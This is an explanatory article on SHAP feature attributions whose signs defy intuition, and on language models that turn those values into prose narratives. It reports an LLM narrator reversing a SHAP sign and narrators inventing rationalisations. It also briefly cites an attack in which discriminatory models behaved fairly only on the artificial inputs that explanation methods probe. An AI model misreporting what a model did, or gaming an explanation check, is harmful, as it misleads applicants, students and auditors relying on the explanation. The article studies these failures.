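# Counterintuitive SHAP values: should a written explanation follow them or correct them?

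## What is a SHAP value, and what makes its sign counterintuitive?

SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model. It splits the prediction among the model's inputs, giving each one a positive or negative number. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the method, which has become the standard one for models that work on tables of data, such as loan applications or school records. Because the numbers suit data scientists better than loan applicants and students, researchers have begun to pass them to a large language model, which writes a short explanation in prose. This works well enough when the signs match what people expect, but sometimes they don't.

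*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026; XAI means explainable AI) reports such a case from a model that predicts whether a secondary-school student will pass. One student's records showed no family support, and that entry had a positive SHAP value, meaning it raised the predicted chance of passing. The language model, DeepSeek-V3-0324, received this value in its input but wrote that the lack of family support counted against the student. The paper attributes the switch to common sense overriding the numbers. The explanation may well be right about schoolchildren, but it reverses the effect that the entry had on the prediction.

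### From a prediction to a SHAP value

The predictive model here was a random forest, a program that combines the outputs of many decision trees. Its inputs, called features, include past failures, weekend drinking, and how often the student goes out. Its prediction is the student's probability of passing. SHAP starts from a baseline, the prediction one would expect before knowing anything about the particular student, which is in effect an average over many students. It then divides the difference between that baseline and this student's prediction among the features. Each feature's share is its SHAP value.

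The rule for sharing out the distance is older than machine learning. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for games in which several players earn a joint payoff and have to divide it. In SHAP the features are the players. Imagine that they become known one at a time. Each arrival moves the expected output up or down, and how far it moves usually depends on which features arrived earlier. Shapley's rule goes through every possible order of arrival, notes how far the output moves when feature i arrives, and takes the average. In symbols, with M features, and with v(S) standing for the output when only the features in the set S are known:

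φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The second bracket is the change in the model's output when i is added to S. The fraction before it is the share of all M! orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. Those members can be arranged in |S|! orders, and the features after i in (M − |S| − 1)! orders.

Take a model with two features, A and B, whose output is a score. The score is 40 when neither feature is known, 50 with A alone, 44 with B alone, and 60 with both. If A is added first, it raises the score by 10, and B then raises it by another 10. If B is added first, it raises the score by 4, and A then raises it by 16. A's SHAP value is the average of its two contributions, (10 + 16) / 2 = 13, and B's is (10 + 4) / 2 = 7. Separately, the features raise the score by 10 and 4, but together they raise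 it by 20, and the formula splits the extra 6 equally between them.

The two SHAP values add up to 20, which is exactly the distance from the baseline of 40 to the prediction of 60. The same holds for any number of features, because in every ordering the moves lead step by step from the baseline to the prediction, and averaging over orderings leaves the total unchanged. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. With φ₀ for the baseline and f(x) for the prediction:

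f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₘ (with m = M, the last feature)

They also require that a missing feature get a value of zero, and that a feature's value not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are. Shapley's rule is the only additive division that satisfies all three conditions.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) restates this theorem and points out that uniqueness holds only once v is fixed, and that the theorem leaves the choice of v open. A random forest cannot ordinarily run with half its inputs missing, so "the output when only S is known" has to be constructed, usually by averaging over possible values of the missing features. With 25 features there are also more than 33 million sets to go through, so software has to take shortcuts. He and Martens used the version of SHAP designed for models built from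 trees.

Local accuracy matters to anyone who rewrites the numbers as text. Suppose a text about the two-feature model kept both sizes right but described B as lowering the score. The contributions would then add up to 40 + 13 − 7 = 46, but the actual output was 60. Readers can see this mismatch in a table, but not in prose that replaces the numbers with "strongly" and "slightly".

### What a plus sign means

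The sign of a SHAP value depends on which outcome is being explained. The probabilities of passing and failing add up to 1, so whatever raises one lowers the other by the same amount. If the school model had predicted failure instead, the absence of family support would have had a negative SHAP value, which would have been just as surprising. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, dealt with this ambiguity by giving the language model SHAP values only for the outcome coded 1 and instructing it to describe every contribution in relation to that outcome.

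The meaning of the code 1 varies between datasets. In the student data, it means passing. In the credit data used in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026), it means default, so a positive SHAP value indicates higher risk. The five datasets in He and Martens include one where 1 means passing an exam and another where it means having a stroke. A reader who takes "positive" to mean "good" will therefore misread some predictions.

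The sign of a SHAP value also depends on the person's value for the feature, not just on the feature itself. Lundberg and Lee show that if a model is a weighted sum of independent features, each SHAP value equals the feature's weight times the difference between the person's value and the average. If past failures have a negative weight in such a model, a student with fewer failures than average still gets a positive SHAP value for them. The family-support finding therefore needs careful wording, because the positive SHAP value was for one student's *lack* of support in one prediction and doesn't justify a general conclusion about families.

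The sign of a SHAP value can contradict what a feature's description suggests, as a credit example from *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) shows. The prompt used in the paper said that a positive value "pushes toward" the adverse outcome. One applicant in the German data had asked for a 48-month loan and had a credit history in the category "critical/other credits". The model predicted a 70% probability of bad credit risk, far above the 25% at which the lender refuses. Yet the credit history had a negative SHAP value, meaning that it lowered the predicted risk, although the word "critical" suggests the opposite. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained this correctly, writing that the credit history "actually worked in your favor" and that over 40% of approved borrowers had the same kind of history.

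### How the numbers become a narrative

Using a large language model to write such texts from SHAP values goes back to Martens, Dams and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-4 a description of the dataset and its features, a brief explanation of SHAP, the prediction, and a table of SHAP values, and asked for a "plausible, fluent story" of no more than eight sentences about why the predictive model could have predicted this outcome. The resulting text is the narrative, and the language model that writes it is the narrator.

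Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues cut the table down to the four features with the largest SHAP values, regardless of sign, and added each feature's average for comparison. Two rows of their example, from a model that predicts whether a football team will have the Man of the Match, look like this:

| Feature | SHAP value | Value for this team | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals scored | +0.134 | 2 | 1.3 |
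| Attempts on goal | −0.051 | 8 | 12.3 |

According to the narrative for this team, its two goals had raised the chance of the award, which was logical since scoring is a key part of a team's performance, and its low number of attempts had reduced the chance. The SHAP table shows whether each feature raised or reduced the chance, but not why. The narrator drew on general knowledge for the explanation because it had been prompted to suggest briefly why each feature could have contributed as it did. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues call these additions assumptions.

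The request is harmless for goals in football. For the student without family support, the same kind of request calls for a reason why going without support would help someone pass, and the narrator has very little information for finding one. It receives the table, the descriptions and the prediction, but it cannot run the random forest or look through the school records. It can keep the sign and offer no reason, keep the sign and make up a reason that nothing in the input supports (a rationalisation), or state the opposite direction, as DeepSeek did (a sign reversal).

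The details of prompts have changed since 2023. He and Martens allowed ten sentences on four features. Van den Bulck and colleagues asked for at most 250 words on three features and told the narrator not to print the SHAP values. They also required advice on what the person should do next, so an error about direction can become a recommendation.

### The table, the model, the data and the world

Suppose a student reads, "The lack of family support lowered your chances of passing." This sentence might be about any of four things, and it can be true of some and false of others.

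| The sentence is about | It is true if |
|---|---|
| The SHAP table | the entry for family support is negative |
| The predictive model | the random forest gives this student a lower probability because of that entry |
| The data | comparable students without family support passed less often in the records |
| The world | going without family support makes it harder for this student to pass |

The table is computed from the model, the model is fitted to the data, and the data record a small part of the world. Each step can lose information. The SHAP calculation involves choices and approximations, and Pratama and Tseng aptly call a set of SHAP values "evidence about a model, not a transcript of it". A model can also learn its data badly, and school records show who passed but not how the same student would have done with more help at home.

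Which of the four a reader wants depends on the purpose. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares a bank with a cancer laboratory. An applicant whom the bank has refused wants to know how the bank's model treated the application, whatever the model's faults. Biologists looking for genes that govern the response to a leukaemia drug have little interest in the particular model they trained, because they want to find a mechanism in nature. Chen and colleagues conclude that the two purposes call for different versions of the SHAP calculation. Narratives for applicants and students resemble the bank's case, but a student presumably also wants to pass, and for that purpose a true statement about the world is more useful than one about a random forest. Much of the disagreement over surprising signs arises because the same narratives are used for both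 purposes.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define an explanation's faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning, and its plausibility as how convincing people find it. Studies of narratives measure faithfulness more narrowly. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues compare the narrative with the SHAP table, and state that this measures faithfulness to the predictive model only on the assumption that the table is itself faithful. He and Martens make the same assumption. This is a sensible way to test a narrator, since the narrator is given only the table. But a narrative can repeat every sign in the table correctly and still misdescribe the model, so each use of "faithful" should specify whether it means faithful to the table or to the model.

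Plausibility depends on the reader's beliefs, mostly about the world, rather than on the table, the model or the data. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want to keep human judgement out of any test of faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to assess faithfulness would not need the explanation. They warn that a judge might read an explanation of a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assume it describes how the model reached that prediction. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because nothing about it prompts the judge to doubt it. Van den Bulck and colleagues use the term "plausible falsehood" for a statement in a narrative, like the one about family support, that sounds reasonable but contradicts the SHAP values.

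A narrative that is faithful to the SHAP table is usually plausible too. For example, goals help a football team, so when the table gives goals a plus sign, a narrative that reports it is both faithful and convincing. But a narrator that ignored the sign and wrote down common sense would produce the same sentence. Readers can tell which of the two the narrator followed only when the sign and common sense disagree.

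A counterintuitive influence is a SHAP value whose sign is the opposite of what common sense or knowledge of the field leads someone to expect. The definition compares the SHAP table with beliefs about the world, so the surprise depends partly on who is looking. A "critical" credit history that counts in an applicant's favour will surprise the applicant more than a loan officer who has seen how many approved borrowers have one. The surprise also does not show why the sign and the expectation disagree. The SHAP calculation may have produced the sign, the forest may have picked up an accident of its data, the records may contain a real pattern with a cause other than the obvious one, or the expectation may be wrong about these students. DeepSeek could not tell which explanation was right, and its sentence about family support gave the reader no hint that there were several.

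## When does a surprising sign reflect something the model learned?

A SHAP value can have a surprising sign even when it describes the model accurately. The surprise then comes from the training records or from the world they describe. The best-documented case is from pneumonia research in the 1990s, long before SHAP existed.

### A treatment missing from the records

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. One of the methods tested produced readable if-then rules, including one that said patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The rule was medically counterintuitive, but it matched the records. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care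 worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. *Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017) adds that people with asthma often seek help sooner.

Some invented figures show why this is dangerous. Suppose that 20% of asthmatic patients would die with ordinary care and 6% die with intensive care, while the death rate among all pneumonia patients is 11%. Because hospitals give asthmatic patients intensive care, the records contain only the 6% rate. A model fitted to those records predicts correctly as long as hospitals keep treating asthmatic patients this way. But if a hospital uses the prediction to send these patients home, the relevant death rate is closer to 20%, which the records don't contain.

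Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.) The project still rejected them for use on patients. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone could see that weight in the model and change it. The researchers could have dealt with asthma in the neural networks too, for example by retraining them without asthmatic patients, but they worried more about similar patterns that nobody had noticed.

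Twenty years later, Caruana's team went back to 14,199 of the patients, about 11% of whom had died. They used a model that adds up one term per feature and a few terms for pairs of features, and asthma again lowered the predicted risk. They propose either deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. The model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. They suspect the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care, but want this investigated before anyone edits those terms. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports the same pattern for heart disease, and explains that the 1990s project missed some of these patterns because its rule-based method had produced no rules about them.

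None of this work used SHAP, but SHAP would have given the same sign. When a model adds up one term per feature and SHAP fills in the missing features independently of the known ones, learning that a patient has asthma changes the output by the same amount whatever else is known. That amount is the asthma term minus its average, and the team had set each term's average to zero, so it is the asthma term itself.

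A SHAP table for an asthmatic patient would therefore list asthma with a negative value. The table would show a narrator that asthma had lowered this model's predicted risk, but it would contain nothing about intensive care, because none of the 46 features records what treatment a patient later received. A language model that had read about the case might mention intensive care anyway. It would be right about asthma, but the same explanation for chest pain would be a guess, and the researchers who had the records only suspected it.

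### Help that goes to those who need it

In the asthma case, a treatment came between the feature and the outcome. For the student whose lack of family support raised the predicted chance of passing, the causation may be reversed, with parents starting to help *because* a child is doing badly. Students without support would then typically be those whose parents saw no need to step in.

This is only a hypothesis about the school data, but it is easy to show that it could produce the sign. Take 200 imaginary students, half of them struggling, and suppose that support helps everyone who gets it:

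| Students | Pass with support | Pass without support |
|---|---|---|
| Struggling | 40 of 80 (50%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Not struggling | 19 of 20 (95%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| All | 59 of 100 (59%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |

Support raises the pass rate among both struggling and non-struggling students, but students without support pass more often overall because most of them were never struggling. A model whose only input is support will learn to associate having no support with passing, which is correct as a prediction.

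However, the forest in He and Martens also had the number of past failures as a feature. If past failures identified the struggling students perfectly, the forest could compare students with similar difficulties, and support would get the sign that common sense expects. So the hypothesis holds only if receiving support carries some information about a student's difficulties that the other features miss. That seems plausible, since a student can struggle for months before failing anything.

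The narrator is told only that this student had no family support, how common support is, and the SHAP value. It isn't told when or why other families began to help. It can correctly write that the entry raised the predicted chance of passing, but it has no grounds for advising the student to turn down help. Prompting it for advice encourages that mistake.

### Suppressor variables

A feature can even get a negative weight when it has no relation to the outcome at all. Such a feature is called a suppressor variable, and it helps the model by cancelling out noise in another feature. Stefan Haufe, Rick Wilming and colleagues, who study what suppressors do to explanations, use an example with two inputs:

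x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

The signal s determines the outcome. The disturbance d is independent of s and has no effect on the outcome. The model doesn't receive s directly, but it can recover s by computing x₁ − x₂. The best predictor therefore gives x₂ a weight of −1, although x₂ alone doesn't help predict the outcome.

Suppose s is how well a student knows the subject and d is how generously the teacher marks. The model uses the school mark, x₁, and a measure of the teacher's generosity, x₂, to predict the result of a national exam marked by strangers. One student knows 2 points more than average and has a teacher who is 3 points more generous than average, so the school mark is 5 points above average. The model subtracts the 3 points of generosity and correctly predicts an exam result 2 points above average.

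If SHAP fills in missing features independently of the known ones, the school mark gets +5 (its weight times its distance from the average) and the teacher's generosity gets −3. A version of SHAP that accounts for the link between the two features gives values closer to zero, which are +2.25 and −0.25 if s and d are normally distributed and have equal variance. The teacher's generosity, the suppressor, still gets a negative value for this student.

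A narrative could then contain the sentence "Having a generous teacher lowered your predicted result." This is true of the model, but many students would conclude that generous teachers are bad for exam results, when in this example the pupils of generous and strict teachers do equally well on average. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues count it as a failing when an explanation gives importance to a feature with no statistical relation to the outcome. But the model does use x₂. Without it, and with s and d varying equally, the best linear predictor would account for only half of the variation in exam results, so an explanation of how the model reached its prediction can hardly leave it out. Their objection is much stronger when the reader wants to learn about exams.

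A narrator given a good description of x₂ might guess that the feature corrects the school mark. The narrator can't confirm this from the SHAP table, because the table covers one student and doesn't show how the two features vary together or how either relates to exam results. If the prompt includes only the three or four largest SHAP values, one of the two features may be missing.

### The "critical" accounts that were in good order

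Van den Bulck and colleagues describe a German credit applicant whose "critical" credit history lowered the predicted risk. The label appears to be wrong, so the applicant probably had nothing critical in their history.

The data describe 1,000 loans that a bank in southern Germany made between 1973 and 1975. The file stores each borrower's credit history as a code, and a separate table gives the meaning of the codes. Most researchers know the data from the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994). In 2019 Ulrike Grömping, of the Beuth University of Applied Sciences in Berlin, published a report correcting the table, and the same repository released a new version of the data. The description of that version, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), refers to "severe errors in the coding information" of the old one. *Algorithmic Fairness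 Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data used in fairness research, lists the corrected codes. For credit history, the two tables compare as follows:

| Code | Meaning in the 1994 table | Corrected meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No credits taken, or all paid back duly | Delay in past payments |
| 1 | All credits at this bank paid back duly | Critical account, or other credits elsewhere |
| 2 | Existing credits paid back duly till now | No credits taken, or all paid back duly |
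| 3 | Delay in past payments | Existing credits paid back duly till now |
| 4 | Critical account, or other credits elsewhere | All credits at this bank paid back duly |

The repayment figures make much more sense with the corrected meanings, which Szepannek and Lübke (2021) used in *Facing the Challenges of Developing Fair Risk Scoring Models*. In their training data, 16% of borrowers who had repaid all their credits at the bank later defaulted, compared with 60% of those with past delays or critical accounts. Under the 1994 table, the accounts labelled critical would have been the safest group in the file.

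Another clue is the figure in Claude's narrative that over 40% of approved borrowers had the same kind of history. In Szepannek and Lübke's training data, past delays and critical accounts together make up only 8% of the loans, while code 4 makes up 29%. So Van den Bulck and colleagues almost certainly used the old labels, and the applicant had code 4. Claude's sentence was faithful to the SHAP table, but it described the record of someone who had apparently repaid every credit at the bank as critical.

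The checking-account codes have the same problem. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) reports that 88.3% of people with "no checking account" were good risks. A prompt in *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning* (2024) presents this to a language model as a surprising fact about borrowers. In the corrected table, the code means a balance of at least 200 Deutsche Mark, so the high share of good risks is unsurprising.

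Comparing several explanation methods doesn't reveal such an error. In *XALIGN*, Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026) trained a random forest on the German data and explained it using two ways of computing SHAP values and LIME, which fits a simple model around each prediction. By all three methods, a "critical account" lowered the predicted risk of bad credit, though one SHAP method showed this only weakly. Fully repaid credit raised the risk. These are the signs one would expect after correcting the codes. The methods agreed because they were explaining the same forest, which uses the codes regardless of what they are called. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues warn that agreement between methods does not make a model correct.

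For the same reason, *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* notes that the wrong table leaves numerical results unchanged but advises against using the old version for work on explanations. A simple count could have raised suspicion, because the old table lists 96.3% of the borrowers as foreign workers, while the true figure is 3.7%.

A narrator can also misread numbers. In the pneumonia data, a 0 often means that nobody took a measurement or that staff assumed it was normal. The model predicts a low risk for patients with a respiration rate of 0. A narrator that received this entry with a negative SHAP value, and no note about the coding, would have to explain why not breathing lowers the risk of death. A careful narrator would suspect the data because that explanation is absurd. By contrast, "critical account" is an ordinary entry in a loan file, so the narrator could see that the label and the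 sign clashed, but not which of them to doubt.

### Unexpected patterns, real and accidental

Correcting the labels in the German data also made one pattern surprising. In Szepannek and Lübke's training data, 21% of borrowers with no property, or none on record, defaulted, compared with 46% of those who owned real estate. The 1994 table reverses these two codes, so the pattern had looked plausible even though the labels were wrong.

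Szepannek and Lübke could see no business reason for the pattern and dropped the feature from their model. The pattern may still be real. Everyone in the file had already persuaded a bank clerk to grant a loan, and applicants without property may have needed to be more convincing in other ways that the file doesn't record. The pattern would then be a selection effect, but this is speculation, and the corrected label could also be wrong.

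Sometimes a surprising sign makes sense with a little more knowledge. Caruana and colleagues also modelled which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of going home. A few recent outpatient visits raised the predicted risk, but 100 to 200 visits in a year lowered it. Many of the patients with that many visits were on dialysis and came once or twice a week for regular care. The model had found a real pattern, and the expectation that more visits must mean more risk needed correcting.

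In other cases the model has learned a chance pattern in its sample, which is called overfitting. In the pneumonia model, the risk score rises steeply with age, levels off, and then drops for patients over 100. Caruana and colleagues refitted the model 100 times on resampled data, and the results at these ages varied so much that the true risk could well be flat. Very few patients were over 95. They suspect mild overfitting, though they mention that people who live this long may be unusually robust. SHAP would show the drop in either case, because it is in the model. A SHAP table for a patient aged 103 would show neither the spread between refits nor the number of patients of that age, so a narrator could not tell that this value was less reliable than the others.

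### Telling the causes apart

All of these explanations can be checked to some extent, but only by someone with access to the data and its history.

| Possible cause | What to check | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label or code | The original documentation, and the number of people in each category | Meanings that differ, or absurd counts |
| Overfitting | The sign after refitting on other samples | A sign that flips or fades |
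| Suppressor variable | The feature's relation to the outcome on its own, and a refit without the feature it corrects | No relation on its own, and no effect left after the refit |
| Reverse causation | Which came first, and how people compare who started out in the same position | A difference that shrinks or reverses |
| Selection or treatment | How people got into the data, and what happened to them before the outcome | Different selection or care for people with the feature |
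| Unexpected but real pattern | All of the above, and then new data from elsewhere | A sign that survives |

It makes sense to check the labels first, because the other checks depend on knowing what the feature is. Refitting the model is also quick and would show whether the family-support sign was an accident of one forest. The next step would be to compare the pass rates of students with and without support. If the rates were the same, a suppressor would become a serious possibility. If students without support passed more often, as in the imaginary school above, the next comparison would be between students who had the same marks *before* any help began. The causes can combine, so finding one doesn't rule out the others.

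Treatment effects are the hardest to test for. The asthma pattern appeared in the rules, in logistic regression and, two decades later, in a new kind of model, so refitting would not have exposed it as misleading. The labels were right, and asthmatic patients did have a lower death rate, so more records from the same hospitals would have made the misleading sign look more certain. Withholding intensive care from some of these patients would show how asthma affects the risk of death without it, but as Caruana and colleagues point out, changing or randomising patients' care to get better data is usually unethical.

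## When does SHAP itself produce the surprising sign?

In the cases so far, the model learned something odd from the records or their labels, and the SHAP values correctly reflected it. But a sign can also be surprising when the model has learned what people would expect. The surprise then comes from the SHAP calculation, which depends on whom SHAP compares the person with, how it averages over orderings, which output scale it divides up, and how it fills in missing features. Small invented models show this best because we can see everything they do.

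### Compared with whom?

Suppose a model scores job applicants and adds 2 points for every year of experience. The average applicant has 8 years, and one applicant has 3. The SHAP value is again the weight times the distance from the average:

2 × (3 − 8) = −10

This model never takes points away for experience. The applicant's three years added 6 points, and their SHAP value is negative only because the applicant is being compared with someone who has 8 years. A narrator could still write, "Your three years of experience lowered your score," and be faithful to the SHAP value. If the employer instead compared the same applicant with recent graduates, who average 1 year, the same model would give a positive SHAP value of 2 × (3 − 1) = +4.

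Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) interpret SHAP values as explaining why a model gave this output rather than its average output, in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. They add that there may be no possible case with the average output, so it may not be what anyone expected. A rejected applicant probably wants to be compared with the people who got the job, which would need a different baseline.

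A yes-or-no entry such as family support is less prone to this problem. If it is coded as 0 or 1, its average over any group that includes both values lies between them. In a weighted sum, a student without support therefore gets a SHAP value with the same sign whatever the group's mix, and only the size changes. In a random forest, which is not a weighted sum, even the sign can change.

The baseline also matters for text. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) examines a language model that classified the film review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. The Shapley value calculation could give misleading contributions for "plot" and "but", depending on how it replaced the missing words, even when it correctly ranked "confusing" and "fun" as the most influential words.

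### Features that change each other's effect

Now suppose a lender's model scores an applicant who has a large existing loan and a high income. SHAP compares this person with a single reference applicant, who has no loan and an ordinary income. The model gives these scores:

| | Ordinary income | High income |
|---|---|---|
| No loan | 0 | 1 |
| Large loan | −4 | 3 |

If the loan comes first, it lowers the score by 4. If the high income comes first, the loan then raises the score from 1 to 3. The loan's SHAP value is the average, (−4 + 2) / 2 = −1, and the income's is (1 + 7) / 2 = +4. The two values add up to the score's total change, from 0 to 3.

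The minus sign for the loan is correct by Shapley's rule. Yet if this applicant paid off the loan and nothing else changed, the score would fall from 3 to 1. The −4 that outweighs everything else comes from a person with a large loan and an ordinary income, which does not describe this applicant. A narrative that included the sign and advice to pay off the loan would be faithful to the SHAP table, but the advice would be harmful.

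Kumar and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which a model multiplies independent features that each have an average of zero. The expected output stays at zero until the last feature is known, so every feature gets an equal share of the prediction. Even if one feature is far from its average and another is close to it, they get the same SHAP value and therefore the same sign.

### Log-odds and probabilities

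Many classifiers calculate in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of the outcome divided by the probability that it does not happen. A log-odds of 0 is a probability of 50%. SHAP can divide up either scale, and the choice can reverse a sign. Take two features, A and B, and again a single reference case:

| Features taken from the person | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 50.0% |
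| A | −1 | 26.9% |
| B | 3 | 95.3% |
| A and B | 4.5 | 98.9% |

In log-odds, A lowers the output by 1 if it comes first and raises it by 1.5 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is +0.25. In probability, the same two steps lower the output by 0.231 and raise it by 0.036, so A's SHAP value is about −0.10.

A single step always goes in the same direction on both scales, because a higher log-odds means a higher probability. But the scales weight the steps differently, since the same change in log-odds moves the probability much more near 50% than near 99%. If a prompt gives SHAP values in log-odds and the prediction in per cent, the narrator may mistakenly write that A raised the person's *probability*, when A's SHAP value in probabilities would be negative.

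### Marginal and conditional SHAP

The generous teacher example used two ways of filling in missing features. Marginal SHAP, also called interventional SHAP, draws their values from the whole dataset, regardless of the known features. Conditional SHAP draws values that are likely given the known features. When the features are independent, the two versions give the same SHAP values.

Suppose a model predicts the risk of dropping out of school, and its output equals the number of absences, x₁. The data also record attendance at a homework club, x₂, which the model ignores. Both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is −0.8. One student has x₂ = 1, so their club attendance is one standard deviation above average.

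Marginal SHAP gives the club a value of 0, because changing x₂ never changes the output. Under conditional SHAP, club attendance carries information about absences. Learning that x₂ = 1 lowers the expected number of absences from 0 to −0.8. If the absences are already known, the club adds nothing. Its conditional SHAP value is therefore (−0.8 + 0) / 2 = −0.4, although the model doesn't use club attendance.

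The SHAP value of the feature that the model does use can also change sign. If the student's absences are slightly below average, at x₁ = −0.2, marginal SHAP gives them −0.2. Conditional SHAP gives them +0.2, because −0.2 is more absences than expected from such a regular visitor to the club. A SHAP table doesn't normally show which version produced it, so the narrator couldn't tell what the plus sign meant.

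Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the marginal version is right for explaining a model. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into a program. Club attendance and absences may be linked in the world, but anyone can change one number and leave the other alone, and the explanation should describe what the program then does. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional expectations and used marginal ones as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that SHAP should have used marginal expectations from the start, and that attempts to replace them with better conditional estimates were a mistake.

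They support this with experiments on linear models, in which conditional SHAP produced larger errors. However, they measured error as the distance from a feature's weight times its deviation from the average, which is what marginal SHAP calculates for a linear model. The experiments show how far apart the two versions can be, but they could hardly have favoured conditional SHAP, so the case for marginal SHAP depends on the causal argument.

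Kumar and colleagues call the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP a "catch-22". Marginal SHAP runs the model on combinations of feature values that may never occur. If one feature is the product of two others, for example, filling it in separately creates impossible cases, and the model's output for them is weak evidence of what it learned. They cite an attack that exploited this weakness with models that discriminated against real people but behaved differently on the artificial cases, so that the explanations looked fair. Conditional SHAP avoids impossible cases, but it needs a second model of how the features depend on each other, and mistakes in that model can end up in the explanation.

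A third proposal is to fill in the missing features using the causal relations between features. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) argues that "interventional" SHAP ignores these real-world relations, and proposes a method that includes them. If the homework club reduces absences, it then makes sense to give the club some credit, but someone has to know that the club has this effect. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) aims to explain both the model and the links between features by splitting the Shapley value into a part for each. For the club, the model's part would be 0 and the whole −0.4 would come from the link with absences.

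The refused applicant in Chen and colleagues' comparison should get marginal SHAP, because it assigns zero to any entry the model doesn't use. The baseline, interactions and output scale can still produce surprising signs, as they did above even without correlated features.

### Credit for a feature that makes no difference

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) make the more radical argument that Shapley values are unsuitable for explanation even when calculated exactly. They consider a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the others take, and which would lose that guarantee if any feature were removed. They show that exact Shapley values can be zero for relevant features and can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones.

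Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, give a small example with two features and four equally likely cases:

| | Feature 2 = 0 | Feature 2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 = 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Feature 1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the case being explained, both features are 1 and the output is 1. When feature 1 is 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of feature 2, yet feature 1's SHAP value is zero. If feature 1 is added first, it raises the expected output from the average of 0.75 to 1. If it is added after feature 2, it lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1. SHAP averages these two changes, which cancel. Feature 2 gets +0.25, although changing it alone would leave the output at 1.

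Whether this is an error depends on what the reader wants to know. SHAP explains why the output is 0.25 above average, and someone who learned only that feature 2 was 1 would be right to expect a higher output. But SHAP would badly mislead someone who wants to know which entry decided the case. Applicants often do want to know that, so the critique matters in their case even if one rejects the general claim that Shapley values are inadequate for explanation.

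The first results assumed yes-or-no features and treated all combinations as equally likely. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends them to yes-or-no functions with any number of features. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, add models with continuous inputs and outputs, including one without jumps. They also quote a defence of SHAP that cites its "demonstrated effectiveness" and discoveries in leading journals. They reply that popularity cannot establish rigour, and they want the most significant conclusions of work that relied on SHAP reassessed. Their examples prove that misleading values can occur in arbitrarily many models, but not how often they occur in a forest trained on school records.

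The same researchers propose corrected scores. They keep Shapley's formula but replace the expected output with a simpler quantity, which is 1 if the known features guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. In the example, feature 1 then gets 1 and feature 2 gets 0, which matches their relevance. Learning another feature can't undo a guarantee, so these scores are never below zero, as the 2024 paper proves. They therefore show which features mattered but not in which direction. A narrator given only these scores would have no sign to report or reverse.

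In the 2026 experiments, the researchers compared the rankings from corrected scores with those from the ordinary SHAP software on 11 datasets. They reported "essentially no correlation", which is too strong for some of the results. On their scale from 0 to 1, average agreement was 0.84 for a decision tree trained on measurements of iris flowers, but close to 0 for images of handwritten digits.

### If the value changed

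A feature can have a positive SHAP value even when increasing it would lower the model's output, though people often take a positive value to mean that an increase would raise the output further. Kumar and colleagues show this with a one-feature model, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A person at x = 1 gets the highest possible score, 2. The average score is 0, so the SHAP value is +2, but any increase in x would lower the score.

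At x = 1.5, two explanation methods would give opposite signs. The score and the SHAP value are both 1.75, but the gradient, the slope of the output at that point, is −1. Both methods are correct, since SHAP compares the person with the average and the gradient compares the person with someone whose x is slightly higher. Researchers call this kind of conflict the disagreement problem. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues drew on measures from research on this problem when they decided to check the signs in narratives.

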